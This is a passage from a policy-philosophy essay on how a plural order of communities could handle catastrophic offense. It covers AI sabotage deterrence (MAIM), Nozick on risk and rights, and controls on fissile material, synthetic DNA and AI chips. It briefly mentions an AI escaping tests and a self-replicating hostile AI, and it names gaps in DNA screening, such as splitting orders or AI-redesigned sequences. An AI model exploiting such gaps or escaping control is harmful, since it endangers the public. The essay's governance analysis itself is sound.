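With δ = 0.9, *v* = 0.2, *s* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1, a state that spends a fifth of its resources on arms gains from attacking only if its chance of winning exceeds 57 per cent. If it spends two-fifths, the threshold falls to 44 per cent, because the peace it would give up is worth less.

The fuller versions of the model let states choose their level of arms and treat war as a series of operations. When defense has a large advantage, a small army is enough to keep the peace. As offense improves, deterring an attack takes more and more arms, until deterrence fails and war breaks out. If offense improves further, wars become shorter and more decisive, and the side that attacks first gains so much that a slightly larger army adds little. Welfare is therefore U-shaped. It is highest when defense has a large advantage, reaches its lowest point somewhere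 in the middle, and partly recovers when attack is very easy.

Bressler and his co-authors offer Japan as one example. From about 1467 to 1600 it was divided among hundreds of warring states, whose rulers found it hard to conquer and hold large territories. New weapons and military organization then helped three successive leaders unite the country, and a long peace followed. Bressler and his co-authors warn against relying on such an outcome, because governments have often overestimated how easy an attack would be. Austria-Hungary's invasion of Serbia in 1914 and Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980 both led to years of fighting.

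Welfare recovers on the far side of the U because one side conquers the other and ends the losses from their rivalry. This is hardly good news for a pluralist order, which can fail through conquest by one of its members. The authors consider a voluntary federation better than unification by war, since it also ends the rivalry but without fighting.

The model also assumes that the winner survives. But an attack might also ruin the attacker, as an uncontrollable disease could. If the probability of this is *q*, the chance of winning needed to justify an attack must be divided by 1 − *q*. In the example with the smaller army, even certain victory would not justify an attack if *q* were above about 43 per cent. A community with ordinary motives would therefore have good reason never to release such a disease unless it had already vaccinated its members.

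However, the model leaves out most of what makes catastrophic offense dangerous to an order of many communities. It has only two states, which attack only on purpose, so it excludes accidents, allies and bystanders. In an order of a thousand communities, a war between two could kill everyone in the other 998. A stronger offense may shorten such a war, but a short war can still ruin everyone, so the model gives no reason to expect welfare to recover in this case.

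### Sabotaging a rival's AI project

Deterrence by retaliation faces a further problem in a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that the winner of the race would dominate everyone else so completely that they could not retaliate. If the winner instead lost control of its AI, everyone else would suffer too, including those who had never joined the race.

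If states that lose a race for AI dominance cannot retaliate afterward, they have to act before a rival wins. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. Each major power watches its rivals' AI projects and disables any that seems likely to give its owner dominance. It begins with covert sabotage and can escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centers and wider hostilities. A state that expects this response has less reason to start such a project.

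The clearest trigger for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems carry out AI research without human help. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) depends on prevention rather than retaliation, and compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. The saboteurs do not need to be able to strike back after losing the race, and the victim does not need to know who they are, since the risk of sabotage can discourage a project either way. MAIM could also stop a merely careless project, which threats of punishment do badly.

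All of this assumes that states can see and stop a dangerous project. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that advanced AI needs billions of dollars of hardware, in data centers so large and hot that they are hard to build underground. They add that most AI companies have weak security, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Critics doubt that states could see enough of each other's AI development for deterrence to work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that chips and data centers reveal little about new algorithms. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, its low cost surprised senior American officials. A state might therefore miss a real threat, or attack a data center that was only running ordinary services. If each side fears a mistaken attack by the other,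 both have a reason to sabotage first, which brings back the danger of a first strike.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds the trigger especially weak. AI systems take over research gradually, so a developer can advance in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can work without a precise trigger. They note that no rival has shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although nobody has specified exactly which attacks would bring a nuclear response. Their point is fair for attacks that everyone would recognize once they happened, but less persuasive for a research project whose most dangerous stage may look much like the one before.

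MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers can restart training from a saved copy, and even Stuxnet probably damaged only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Airstrikes might do more damage, but they could start a war. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, add that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone, because a state that gives up its program loses about as much as it would if rivals wrecked it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still force a determined racer to spend heavily on protection and might push it toward less dangerous methods.

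Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect any such standoff to be temporary, because better algorithms and hardware will eventually make huge data centers unnecessary. They also fear that developers will protect their projects so well against hacking and covert sabotage that only missiles could stop them. But they note that an unrestrained race would also increase the risk of nuclear war, and they do not claim to know which risk is greater. Their uncertainty seems reasonable. MAIM might work for a while, but nobody has shown that states could sustain it for decades.

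Other strategists at RAND, an American research organization, propose different routes to stability. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and learn to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces.

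### Hundreds of saboteurs

Most discussion of AI deterrence concerns the United States and China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states choosing between racing and pausing, and justifies including only two by the concentration of computing power and talent. A pluralist order could not rely on that concentration lasting, especially if developers release the weights of capable models.

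Having more communities would bring some advantages, including better detection. If each of 200 communities had an independent 10 per cent chance of noticing a dangerous project, at least one almost certainly would. But false alarms would also increase. Suppose each community watches every other, and in any year has a 1 in 100,000 chance of mistaking a given neighbor's harmless project for a dangerous one and attacking it. With two communities, a mistaken attack would happen about once in 50,000 years. With 200, there are 39,800 pairs of watcher and watched, so one would happen about every two and a half years.

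The unilateralist's curse makes this worse, because the most alarmed community decides whether an attack takes place. Agreeing on triggers would also be harder. Hendrycks and Khoja expect rivals to clear up ambiguous threats through continuing dialogue, but 200 communities would need 19,900 dialogues, one for each pair. They would more likely set up a common body to decide which projects were dangerous, and that body would already do part of a central guard's work.

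MAIM would not work against open-weight models, because they run on computers scattered among many owners and there is no single data center to attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors want to keep dangerous capabilities in the hands of rational actors, because others may not respond to threats. Their strategy therefore needs controls on who gets these capabilities as well as deterrence.

### Alliances that grow into a guard

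Communities too weak to deter an attacker alone could form an alliance to defend one another. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick gives a reason to think that such alliances would eventually merge or give way to a single alliance. He imagines people without a government who pay competing agencies to protect them and settle their disputes. Sooner or later, two agencies disagree about who is in the right and fight.

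Nozick considers three outcomes of fighting between two agencies. If one agency usually wins, the loser's clients leave for the winner. If each wins near its own base, people move closer to their agency or change to the local one, and a border forms between the two. If the agencies are evenly matched and fight often, they tire of fighting and agree to accept the rulings of a common judge. In each case, nearly everyone in a given area ends up under one system. Nozick calls the result a dominant protective association, which resembles a state although nobody set out to create one.

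He adds that protection is an unusual product because its value depends on what other people have bought. The second-best agency may lose whenever it meets the best one, so customers keep moving to the strongest agency and its rivals become weaker still.

Nozick's argument about people applies only partly to communities. States have had competing alliances for centuries without one absorbing the rest, and they have often joined forces against the strongest power instead of seeking its protection. A community with a hostile army at its border cannot change alliances as easily as a customer changes suppliers. Catastrophic offense also rules out Nozick's first outcome, in which the loser's clients move to the winner, in many cases, because a losing alliance could still ruin the winner. The alliances would then have to choose between a common judge and a lasting standoff.

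A standoff between two large alliances would reduce the number of parties that could start a war on purpose, but not the number of laboratories where an accident could happen. It might also turn small quarrels into large wars, because each alliance would have promised to defend every member. After the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914, such commitments helped turn a dispute between Austria-Hungary and Serbia into a world war.

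If one alliance became dominant, it could act as an enforcing agency. Kukathas's archipelago, which has no ranking of authorities, would then be hard to maintain. A guard that grew out of military competition would have only the limits its members had thought to demand as it formed. The strongest communities would have the most influence over it, since the alliance would need them most. Communities that expect such a guard would do better to agree on its powers early, while the weaker ones can still bargain by threatening to join another alliance.

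### Distance in space

If communities on Earth cannot protect themselves from each other, some of them might move farther away. Stephen Hawking and others urged people to settle other worlds so that no single disaster could kill everyone. If the worlds were truly isolated, this would make it much more likely that some people survive. A world with a 1 per cent risk of destruction each year has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. With ten such worlds, the chance that at least one lasts is 99 per cent. Settling other worlds would also restore some of the value of the right to leave, because people could go where a catastrophe at home would not reach them.

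This argument holds only if each catastrophe is confined to the world where it starts. If the same 1 per cent hazard came from a weapon that could reach all ten worlds, the chance that any of them lasted a century would again be at most 37 per cent.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that settling the solar system would probably make humanity less safe. Anyone who can deflect an asteroid from the Earth may also be able to steer one toward it. Settlements would have their own interests and might come to see the Earth or each other as enemies, and there would be no authority above them to keep the peace. Deudney would put off large-scale settlement and concentrate on security on Earth.

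His objection is strongest for settlements within the solar system, where ships and weapons could travel between worlds in months or years. The nearest other star is about 4.2 light-years away. At a tenth of the speed of light, the journey would take about 42 years, and a disease that broke out on board would become apparent long before the ship arrived.

Some weapons might still cross that distance. A one-tonne projectile moving at a tenth of the speed of light would carry as much energy as about 100 megatons of explosive, roughly twice the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. If the target could see the launch, it would have about 38 years' warning, or about two weeks if the projectile moved at 99 per cent of the speed of light. Deterrence would be weak, since retaliation might arrive long after the people who ordered the attack had died, and any inspection report would be more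 than four years old on arrival.

Killing everyone would be much harder than destroying one world if people lived on many. If an attacker aimed at a thousand settlements and had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each, ten would survive on average. The attacker would also have to find them all, including any that had moved or hidden. To overcome the protection that dispersal gives, a weapon would have to spread by itself. A hostile AI system might do so by building copies of itself at each star it reached. Bostrom mentions a more extreme possibility, that a physics experiment might trigger vacuum decay, though analysis suggests the chance is negligible.

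Dispersal over interstellar distances would therefore probably make human extinction less likely, but it would do little to protect the people on any particular world. It is also far in the future, since nobody has built a settlement beyond Earth that could survive without supplies from Earth. But AI systems as good at hacking as the best of 2026 may be available to anyone within a year or so.

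## Deciding what the rules may forbid before anyone is harmed

Threats of punishment do little to prevent accidents, and nobody can yet escape to another star. To be safe from catastrophic offense, an order would therefore have to stop some projects before they hurt anyone. But its rules forbid harm, and a community that only builds the means of harm has not yet harmed anyone.

Three invented cases help compare the possible rules. One community keeps a weapon that could kill all eight billion people, and vows never to use it. There is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that its leaders will break the vow, and a 1 in 10 million chance that the weapon will go off by accident. Another community trains a powerful AI system that it believes is safe. It puts the yearly chance that the system kills everyone at 1 in 10 million, while its neighbors put it at 1 in 1,000. A third publishes a method for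 making a virus that could also kill everyone. If 100,000 people have the skill to use the method, and one person in a million would use it, there is a 9.5 per cent chance that at least one of them will.

### How slight a risk violates a right

Nozick asks how small a probability of harm is enough to violate the rights of the person exposed to it. Shooting someone plainly violates their rights, but running a train past their house also has some small chance of killing them. He compares mines and railways with forcing passersby into a game of Russian roulette, played with a gun that has enough chambers to make the game no more dangerous than the trains. Most people would allow the trains and forbid the game, because trains are useful. But Nozick points out that without a government, nobody is entitled to decide for everyone which risks are worth taking.

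If every risk violates a right, almost nothing is allowed. Theories of natural property rights have usually supported leaving business alone, but Railton (1985), in *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, argues that they have different implications when applied to pollution. A factory chimney drops soot on thousands of properties without their owners' consent, and a ban on all such intrusions would close most factories.

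If small risks are allowed, however, a community may take a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, which amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. The philosopher Dennis McKerlie, in *Rights and Risk* (1986), concludes that a morality based on rights "cannot handle risk in a satisfactory way". One of his objections is that considering each person's claim separately favors spreading a risk until nobody faces enough of it to complain. For example, a rule that forbids only risks of death above 1 in 1,000 per person would stop a factory from exposing ten neighbors to a 1 per cent risk each, or 0.1 expected deaths in total. The same rule would permit the one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, with 80,000 times as many expected deaths.

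One remedy would be to give rights to groups, which conflicts with the idea that rights belong to individuals. This matters less in a pluralist order, whose rules already protect communities. But group rights help only with some risks. If a pollutant gives each of a million people an independent one-in-a-million chance of dying, there is a 63 per cent chance that somebody in the community dies, and the community can object to that. If a virus poses the same risk to each person but will kill either everyone or no one, the chance that anybody dies is only one in a million. The community then has to object on the basis of how many people would die, as well as how likely it is.

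### Limits on probability and expected harm

The simplest rule would forbid any project whose yearly chance of catastrophe exceeds a fixed limit, such as one in a million. In the earlier survival model, a thousand communities at that limit have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century. But the limit would have to cover everything a community does. If it applied to each act separately, and every community carried out one act at the limit each week, the order's chance of lasting a century would be about half of one per cent.

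If 10,000 communities were at the limit, the order's chance of lasting a century would fall to 37 per cent, so the order would also need a cap on the total. Nozick sees a similar problem with acts that are tolerable one at a time but dangerous together. In his theory, a protective agency has only the rights that its members transferred to it, and no member had the right to choose which of these acts may continue.

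People whose acts carry risk could agree to limit themselves, and Nozick suggests that they might allocate permits at random and perhaps let people sell them. An order that capped its total hazard at 1 in 1,000 a year could issue a hundred permits, each allowing a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year. But each community would do best by staying out of the agreement while the others kept to it. Nozick also rejects the principle that those who benefit from other people's restraint owe the same restraint. On his theory, the others could not force a community that stayed out to join unless its own risk was already high enough to forbid. A pluralist order would therefore do better to make accepting the cap a condition of joining the order.

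Another possible rule would limit expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. This is much stricter about catastrophes. If the limit were one expected death a year, a project's yearly chance of killing everyone would have to be below 1 in 8 billion, and all three projects would fail. By the statistical rule used earlier, showing from experience that a project met this limit would take about 24 billion years of operation without a disaster. A theoretical argument might support such a low figure, but the chance of a mistake in the argument would probably be much greater than 1 in 8 billion.

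Nozick had a different objection to this rule. The natural-rights tradition holds that stealing even a penny or a pin violates someone's rights, so it has no minimum harm to use as the limit. If a life is worth $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing somebody already has an expected cost of one cent. A limit that low would forbid much of ordinary life. Nozick found it "difficult to imagine a principled way" for the tradition to draw the line. He thought a better theory might decide by something other than probability, but he knew of no satisfactory one.

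One later candidate is the right that Lercher (2007) defends in *Are There Any Environmental Rights?*, a right against risks that others impose negligently, recklessly or intentionally. A publisher who knew what some readers were likely to do and published anyway would violate this right. AI developers who tested their system carefully but were honestly mistaken would not violate it, because they were not at fault. The unilateralist's curse makes such mistakes likely when many communities decide for themselves.

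Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, looks for the solution in risk rather than rights. He distinguishes how probable a harm is from how abnormal it would be. By the second standard, an AI system's escape from a test is a serious risk even if such escapes are rare, because they have happened before and another would no longer be abnormal. This might help with the AI case, but an abnormal accident can kill as many people as a normal one.

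### Compensation and consent

Nozick considers forbidding a risky act, allowing it if the actor compensates anyone who is actually harmed, and allowing it if the actor compensates everyone exposed to the risk, whether or not they come to harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* calls this part of his argument a surprising turn, because it lets people do some things to others without their consent if they compensate them enough. If adequate compensation is impossible, they still need consent.

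Catastrophic offense is the clearest case of this. If everyone dies, nobody is left to pay or be paid. Even after 1.2 billion deaths, Bostrom's threshold for devastation, compensation at $10 million per life would take roughly a century of world output. Nozick suggests that people could benefit from compensation for their own deaths by selling the right to it while they are alive. But a company that bought those rights could not expect to collect after a catastrophe.

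Paying everyone in advance avoids this problem. At $10 million per life, a project that exposed everyone in the world to a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death would owe each person $10 a year, or $80 billion in total. Few communities could afford that, and those few would have a strong reason to make their projects safer. But the price depends on who estimates the risk. In the AI case, the developers would offer each person $1, while their neighbors would demand $10,000.

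Nozick also gives a reason to forbid some acts even when the actor would compensate the victims. If assault were legal for anyone who paid the victim afterward, people who were never attacked would still live in fear, and nobody would compensate them for it. This reason applies strongly to the stored weapon, which could frighten the whole world for as long as it exists.

People might instead consent to the risk. Nozick discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Charles Fried, who thought people would agree to let each other impose normal risks of death, since each would gain the freedom to do the same. This makes sense for driving, because most people want to drive. But a monastery that has no use for a powerful AI system would gain nothing from the right to train a dangerous one, so it would have no reason to agree. A rule that required every community's explicit consent would in practice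 be a ban, because even if each of a thousand communities had an independent 99 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agreed would be about 1 in 23,000.

### Acts that do no harm without a further decision

Nozick's discussion of preemptive attack offers a test that does not depend on probability alone. Suppose a country spins a roulette wheel that has a 2.5 per cent chance of inflicting the damage of war on its neighbor. He thinks the neighbor may use force in self-defense, but would not be justified in attacking a country that is merely building up its army, even if experts think there is the same 2.5 per cent chance that this will lead to war. The difference is that the spinning wheel can cause harm without anyone making another choice, while the country with the growing army would still have to decide to attack.

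He tentatively concludes that others may not prohibit an act that is "harmless without a further major decision to commit wrong", unless the actor already plans to commit the wrong. He also mentions stricter versions. One would let people forbid only the last wrong decision needed to cause the harm. Another would let them forbid only passing the last clear point at which that decision can be reversed. He does not choose between them.

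Under this principle, the neighbors could not take the stored weapon merely because its owners might later break their vow. They could object to the risk of an accident, but in the example that risk is only 1 in 10 million a year. This would change if the owners connected the weapon to a machine that would fire it automatically, because then nobody would need to make a further decision.

The AI system is more like the roulette wheel. If the developers lose control of it, the disaster can happen without their making any further decision. The system may make choices of its own, but those are not choices the developers can still refuse to make. The developers may have to decide to start the system after training it, but since they believe it is safe, they would not think they were deciding to commit a wrong.

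Nozick's view would probably allow someone to publish a method for making a virus. His example is publishing the plans of bank alarm systems, which does no harm unless somebody else decides to rob a bank. He leaves open whether people may forbid acts that clearly serve only to help wrongdoers, but the virus method might also help people develop a vaccine.

The principle seems too permissive here. It is reasonable not to assume that any particular reader will do wrong, but if 10 million people could use the method and one in a million would, we should expect about ten to use it, and the chance that none would is about 1 in 22,000. For the publisher, so many independent decisions are much like a roulette wheel. Nobody can reverse a catastrophe, either, whereas a bank can change its alarms after a robbery. Nozick does hold that someone who persuades another person to commit a crime shares responsibility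 for it, but that does not cover a publisher who only wants to inform other researchers.

The principle also leaves little time to act. Nozick considers the objection that people who wait for a rival to do wrong may by then be too weak to stop it. He replies that if the rival has good reasons for its early steps and has not committed itself to doing wrong, it is "not absurd" to make the others wait. This reply is harder to accept when those who wait may die, rather than only become weaker.

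The stricter versions might also require closer surveillance. To stop the release of a virus at the last possible moment, a guard would have to be in the laboratory when somebody opened the container. Enforcing a ban on making the virus might require only occasional inspections. Waiting longer to intervene gives the builders more freedom to build but could leave them with much less privacy.

### Paying communities to stop

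Nozick uses the term "preventive restraint" for restrictions that reduce the risk of people violating others' rights. His examples include gun control and making dangerous people report to an official every week. He does not reject all such measures, because legal systems that forbid private punishment do so partly to prevent mistakes. But he would rule them out if the feared harm depends on a wrong decision the person has not yet made.

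Even where restraint is legitimate, Nozick requires those who impose it to compensate the people they restrain for the disadvantages it causes. He says that if the public locked people up because they might be dangerous, it would have to provide a pleasant place, perhaps with resort hotels and recreation. He concludes that there is "little, if any, scope for legitimate preventive restraint".

This objection has less force against a ban on a community's project, since its members remain free and can do other work. Nozick's principle of compensation also limits what they can claim. If the public forbids someone with epilepsy to drive, it must help with the extra cost of taxis, because most people drive and life is hard without a car. It owes nothing to a manufacturer who must give up an unusually dangerous process but has other profitable work.

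By this standard, the community could claim little compensation for losing a weapon that most communities never had, unless it needed the weapon for defense. Nozick says that a dominant agency that stops outsiders from enforcing their own rights against its clients must protect those outsiders from its clients. An enforcing agency that took the weapon would similarly owe the community protection.

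The AI developers would have a stronger claim to compensation if everyone else could use similar systems. Suppose a ban put them at a disadvantage worth $500 million a year. The other 999 communities would each have to pay about $500,000 a year. If they thought their extra safety was worth less than this, Nozick would say they should not impose the ban. Requiring payment would discourage exaggerated fears, but it might also defeat a good ban, because each community would prefer to let the others pay.

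Compensation might also tempt communities to start dangerous projects just to be paid to stop. Nozick considers a similar case, in which a man plans an ugly building only so that his neighbors will pay him not to build it. In his view, people who sell their restraint this way may charge only for what they actually give up, which in such a case is nothing. The enforcing agency would still have to determine whether a community really intended to pursue its project.

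### When constraints give way

The enforcing agency might also stop a project even if this violated a peaceful community's rights. In his footnote on catastrophic moral horror, Nozick leaves open "what the resulting structure might look like" if rights give way in such cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also fails to explain why rights should always outweigh people's well-being outside such cases.

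One answer is what philosophers call "threshold deontology", the view that people must respect a constraint unless doing so would allow harm above some threshold. If the threshold were a million expected deaths, the agency could override the rights of a community whose project had more than a 1 in 8,000 chance of killing everyone. The stored weapon, with about 800,000 expected deaths a year, would fall just below the threshold, while the published method, with about 760 million, would be far above it.

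This rule could justify almost anything. An official who suspected that a project had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone might claim the right to bomb the city around it. If the agency waited until it was nearly certain of a catastrophe, it would often be too late to prevent it. Setting different thresholds for different measures would be safer. A 1 in 8,000 chance might justify stopping the project, for instance, while killing innocent people would require a much higher chance and no other way to prevent the disaster.

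### Applying the rules to the three cases

The table shows what each rule would do in the three cases. It applies Nozick's principle together with the limit of one in a million a year.

| Rule | Stored weapon | AI system | Published method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid yearly risks above one in a million | Forbidden | Allowed by the developers' estimate, forbidden by the neighbors' | Forbidden |
| Forbid more than one expected death a year | Forbidden | Forbidden by either estimate | Forbidden |
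| Require payment in advance for the risk | $8 trillion a year | $8 billion or $80 trillion a year | $7,600 trillion |
| Require every community's consent | Forbidden unless all agree | Forbidden unless all agree | Forbidden unless all agree |
| Ignore harms that need a further wrong decision | Allowed | Allowed by the developers' estimate, forbidden by the neighbors' | Allowed |
| Override rights above a million expected deaths | Rights hold | Rights hold by the developers' estimate, but not by the neighbors' | Override |

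The limit of one in a million seems the most workable of these rules, but only if the risk includes what later leaders and strangers are likely to do. If the limit applied to every kind of harm, it would interfere with much of ordinary life. It would forbid many chemistry books, for example, because some reader might use them to poison someone. The order could avoid this by applying the limit only to acts that could devastate all the communities and keeping Nozick's principle for everything else. A community could then publish the plans of a bank alarm, but not a method for making a virus that could kill billions.

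A ban limited to acts that could devastate the world would partly answer Scott Alexander's worry that banning indirect harm lets people control one another's lives, since most ways of living would fall outside it. But whoever decided which acts to ban would have a reason to keep adding more.

### Who judges the risk

Nozick describes two groups who each trust their own way of enforcing justice and think the other's is very dangerous. They may not agree on how to settle the dispute, because each may prefer to fight than accept a wrong decision. In practice, the stronger side decides. The dominant protective agency in Nozick's account grants that everyone has a right to resist dangerous procedures, but it alone has the power to act on its own judgment. If communities disagreed about an AI system, the enforcing agency would be in the same position.

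The developers are poor judges of their own project because they hope to gain from it. The unilateralist's curse is another reason not to let them decide alone, and a reason not to give every neighbor a veto. A panel of judges would be a compromise between the two. Suppose nine judges each have an independent 20 per cent chance of wrongly calling a safe project dangerous. If one vote were enough for a ban, the chance of banning the project would be 87 per cent. If a ban needed five votes, the chance would be 2 per cent. In practice, the judges' errors would not be fully independent, because the judges would rely on much of the same evidence.

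The communities could also agree on the limit before they knew whose project the panel would judge. They would then have already decided how much risk to accept, and the panel would only have to estimate the project's risk. This would not help with a community that distrusted the panel itself.

The order must also decide who bears the burden of proof. Nozick discusses people who punish others without good evidence of guilt. He says that someone who knows an act would violate another person's rights unless some condition holds may not do it until they have checked the condition from the best position they could feasibly be in. Under this principle, AI developers could not rely on a sincere belief that their system is safe. They would have to test it as well as they could, and probably let outsiders test it too.

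Nozick also says that people have a right to see evidence that a system of justice is reliable before anyone uses it on them. Neighbors could claim a similar right to see evidence that an AI system is safe, though developers might have to reveal some secrets to provide it.

Putting the burden of proof on the developers would prevent some disasters, but it would also stop some safe projects whose developers could not prove their safety. The agency would seldom learn which bans had been mistakes, because a system that nobody runs provides little evidence of what it would have done.

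## Controlling and inspecting the inputs to dangerous technology

A ban on dangerous projects does little good unless the enforcing agency can find out who is breaking it. Watching the few things that a dangerous project needs is much less intrusive than searching every building, when nearly all of them contain nothing dangerous. A material, machine or service is a controlled input if a dangerous project cannot do without it and so few suppliers provide it that somebody can check who gets it.

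Input control works only if a dangerous project needs the input, few suppliers can provide it, nothing else can replace it, and inspectors can see where it goes. A gap in any of these conditions can undo most of the benefit. In the survival model, an order of a thousand communities had a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century if defenses stopped 99 per cent of attempts at catastrophic offense. If input controls stop 99 per cent of the attempts that use the controlled input, but one attempt in ten uses a substitute nobody checks, they stop only 89 per cent of all attempts, and the order's chance of lasting a century falls to 34 per cent.

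### Fissile material

Nuclear weapons meet the four conditions fairly well, because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium and few can produce either. The basic physics has been public for decades, but Bostrom notes that only states are known to have owned nuclear weapons.

Nuclear controls have still been far from complete. Nine states have the bomb, and at the peak of the Cold War the world had some 70,000 warheads. Inspectors have also needed help from national intelligence agencies, which have identified undeclared nuclear sites for the International Atomic Energy Agency to investigate (Aarne and Petrie, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, 2025). New technology could also make bomb material easier to produce. Bostrom would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because a method that used less energy or a smaller plant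 would remove barriers to building a bomb, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for that.

A pluralist order could easily live with controls like these. A monastery has no use for enriched uranium and would never meet an inspector.

### Synthetic DNA

Biologists can order custom DNA from companies that make and ship it. Scientists have known for more than 20 years that they can reconstruct viruses this way, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it looks into the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter that asked Congress to make screening compulsory and described it as one of the most effective and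 least restrictive safeguards available.

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces American screening policy from voluntary guidance in 2010 to a 2023 executive order that made screening a condition of federal research funding. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules within 90 days. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) pointed out that more than 400 days had passed without a clear result.

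The replacement came on 5 November 2026. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news article relaying reporting by *Science*, federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers, who must verify customers' identities and screen orders. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days.

Biosecurity experts quoted in the article welcomed the policy but found several gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT noted that it covers only federally funded researchers and exempts sequences shorter than 50 base pairs (the "letters" of DNA), which a determined attacker might order from several companies and join together. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins added that it does not apply to the many benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter a pathogen's DNA without synthesizing it from scratch. The government also assigned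 oversight to its standards agency, NIST, without giving it enough money for the job.

Congress could extend the rules beyond federal grantees. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which two senators introduced in January, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to regulate DNA synthesis. Every supplier would then have to screen both orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. After the November policy came out, NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* still called for Congress to act.

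Outside the rules for federal grantees, screening of synthetic DNA orders is voluntary. Gammack, who heads a company that sells synthetic DNA, complains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that suppliers who skip screening may win the orders that careful ones turn away. He also warns that AI can redesign a sequence to keep a dangerous function while no longer resembling anything in the screening databases. Even universal screening would then miss some orders unless the methods improved.

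*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. More than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen orders, and 90 per cent should recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90 per cent refers only to suppliers that screen, up to 28 per cent of all suppliers would still fill a dangerous order. At that rate, someone who tried five suppliers at random would have about an 81 per cent chance of finding one. This is why Monrad and his co-authors also want to keep attackers uncertain about which suppliers are lax, and why suppliers would need to warn each other about orders they refuse.

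ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* estimates that China has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers, and warns that a single poorly regulated supplier can defeat the system for everyone. A pluralist order would have the same problem with its laxest community. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests a way to spread screening without a treaty. If the United States allows only suppliers that screen into its market, foreign companies that want American customers will have a reason to comply. Communities could also buy only from suppliers that screen, without forcing anyone to do so. But this would not influence a supplier whose business came from customers everyone else had refused.

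Bostrom proposes going further by having a few closely monitored companies provide DNA synthesis as a service instead of letting anyone buy a machine. This would make the input scarce again, but it would somewhat hinder laboratories that want to work independently.

### AI chips

Advanced AI chips are scarcer than synthetic DNA. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that this concentration makes it feasible to track every new AI chip from the factory to its data center, and to halt production if tracking fails. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a chip registry to the accounts inspectors keep of nuclear material.

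The comparison is imperfect because ordinary businesses need AI chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) observes that computing power has a wider mix of harmless and harmful uses than fissile material or even DNA synthesis tools. A secret stock of enriched uranium is good reason for alarm, but the same data center could be used to design a weapon or a medicine. Inspectors would therefore have to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are.

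No such system is in place. The United States restricts exports of powerful AI chips, and Aarne and Petrie judged in 2025 that the restrictions covered the right chips, since buyers had moved from legal evasion to widespread smuggling. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying international agreements and found that the technical details of tracking and monitoring were still unfinished. Most of the proposed measures are for facilities that inspectors already know about, and fewer are for finding hidden ones.

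Many facilities could remain hidden. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners, but its catalog of large data centers gives locations for only 15 per cent of all these chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, enough to fill a hundred data centers with 10,000 chips each.

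Starting a chip register early would help inspectors. If every new chip were registered, they would have to search only for chips made before the register began, and those would gradually become obsolete.

### How an inspector can learn one fact and nothing else

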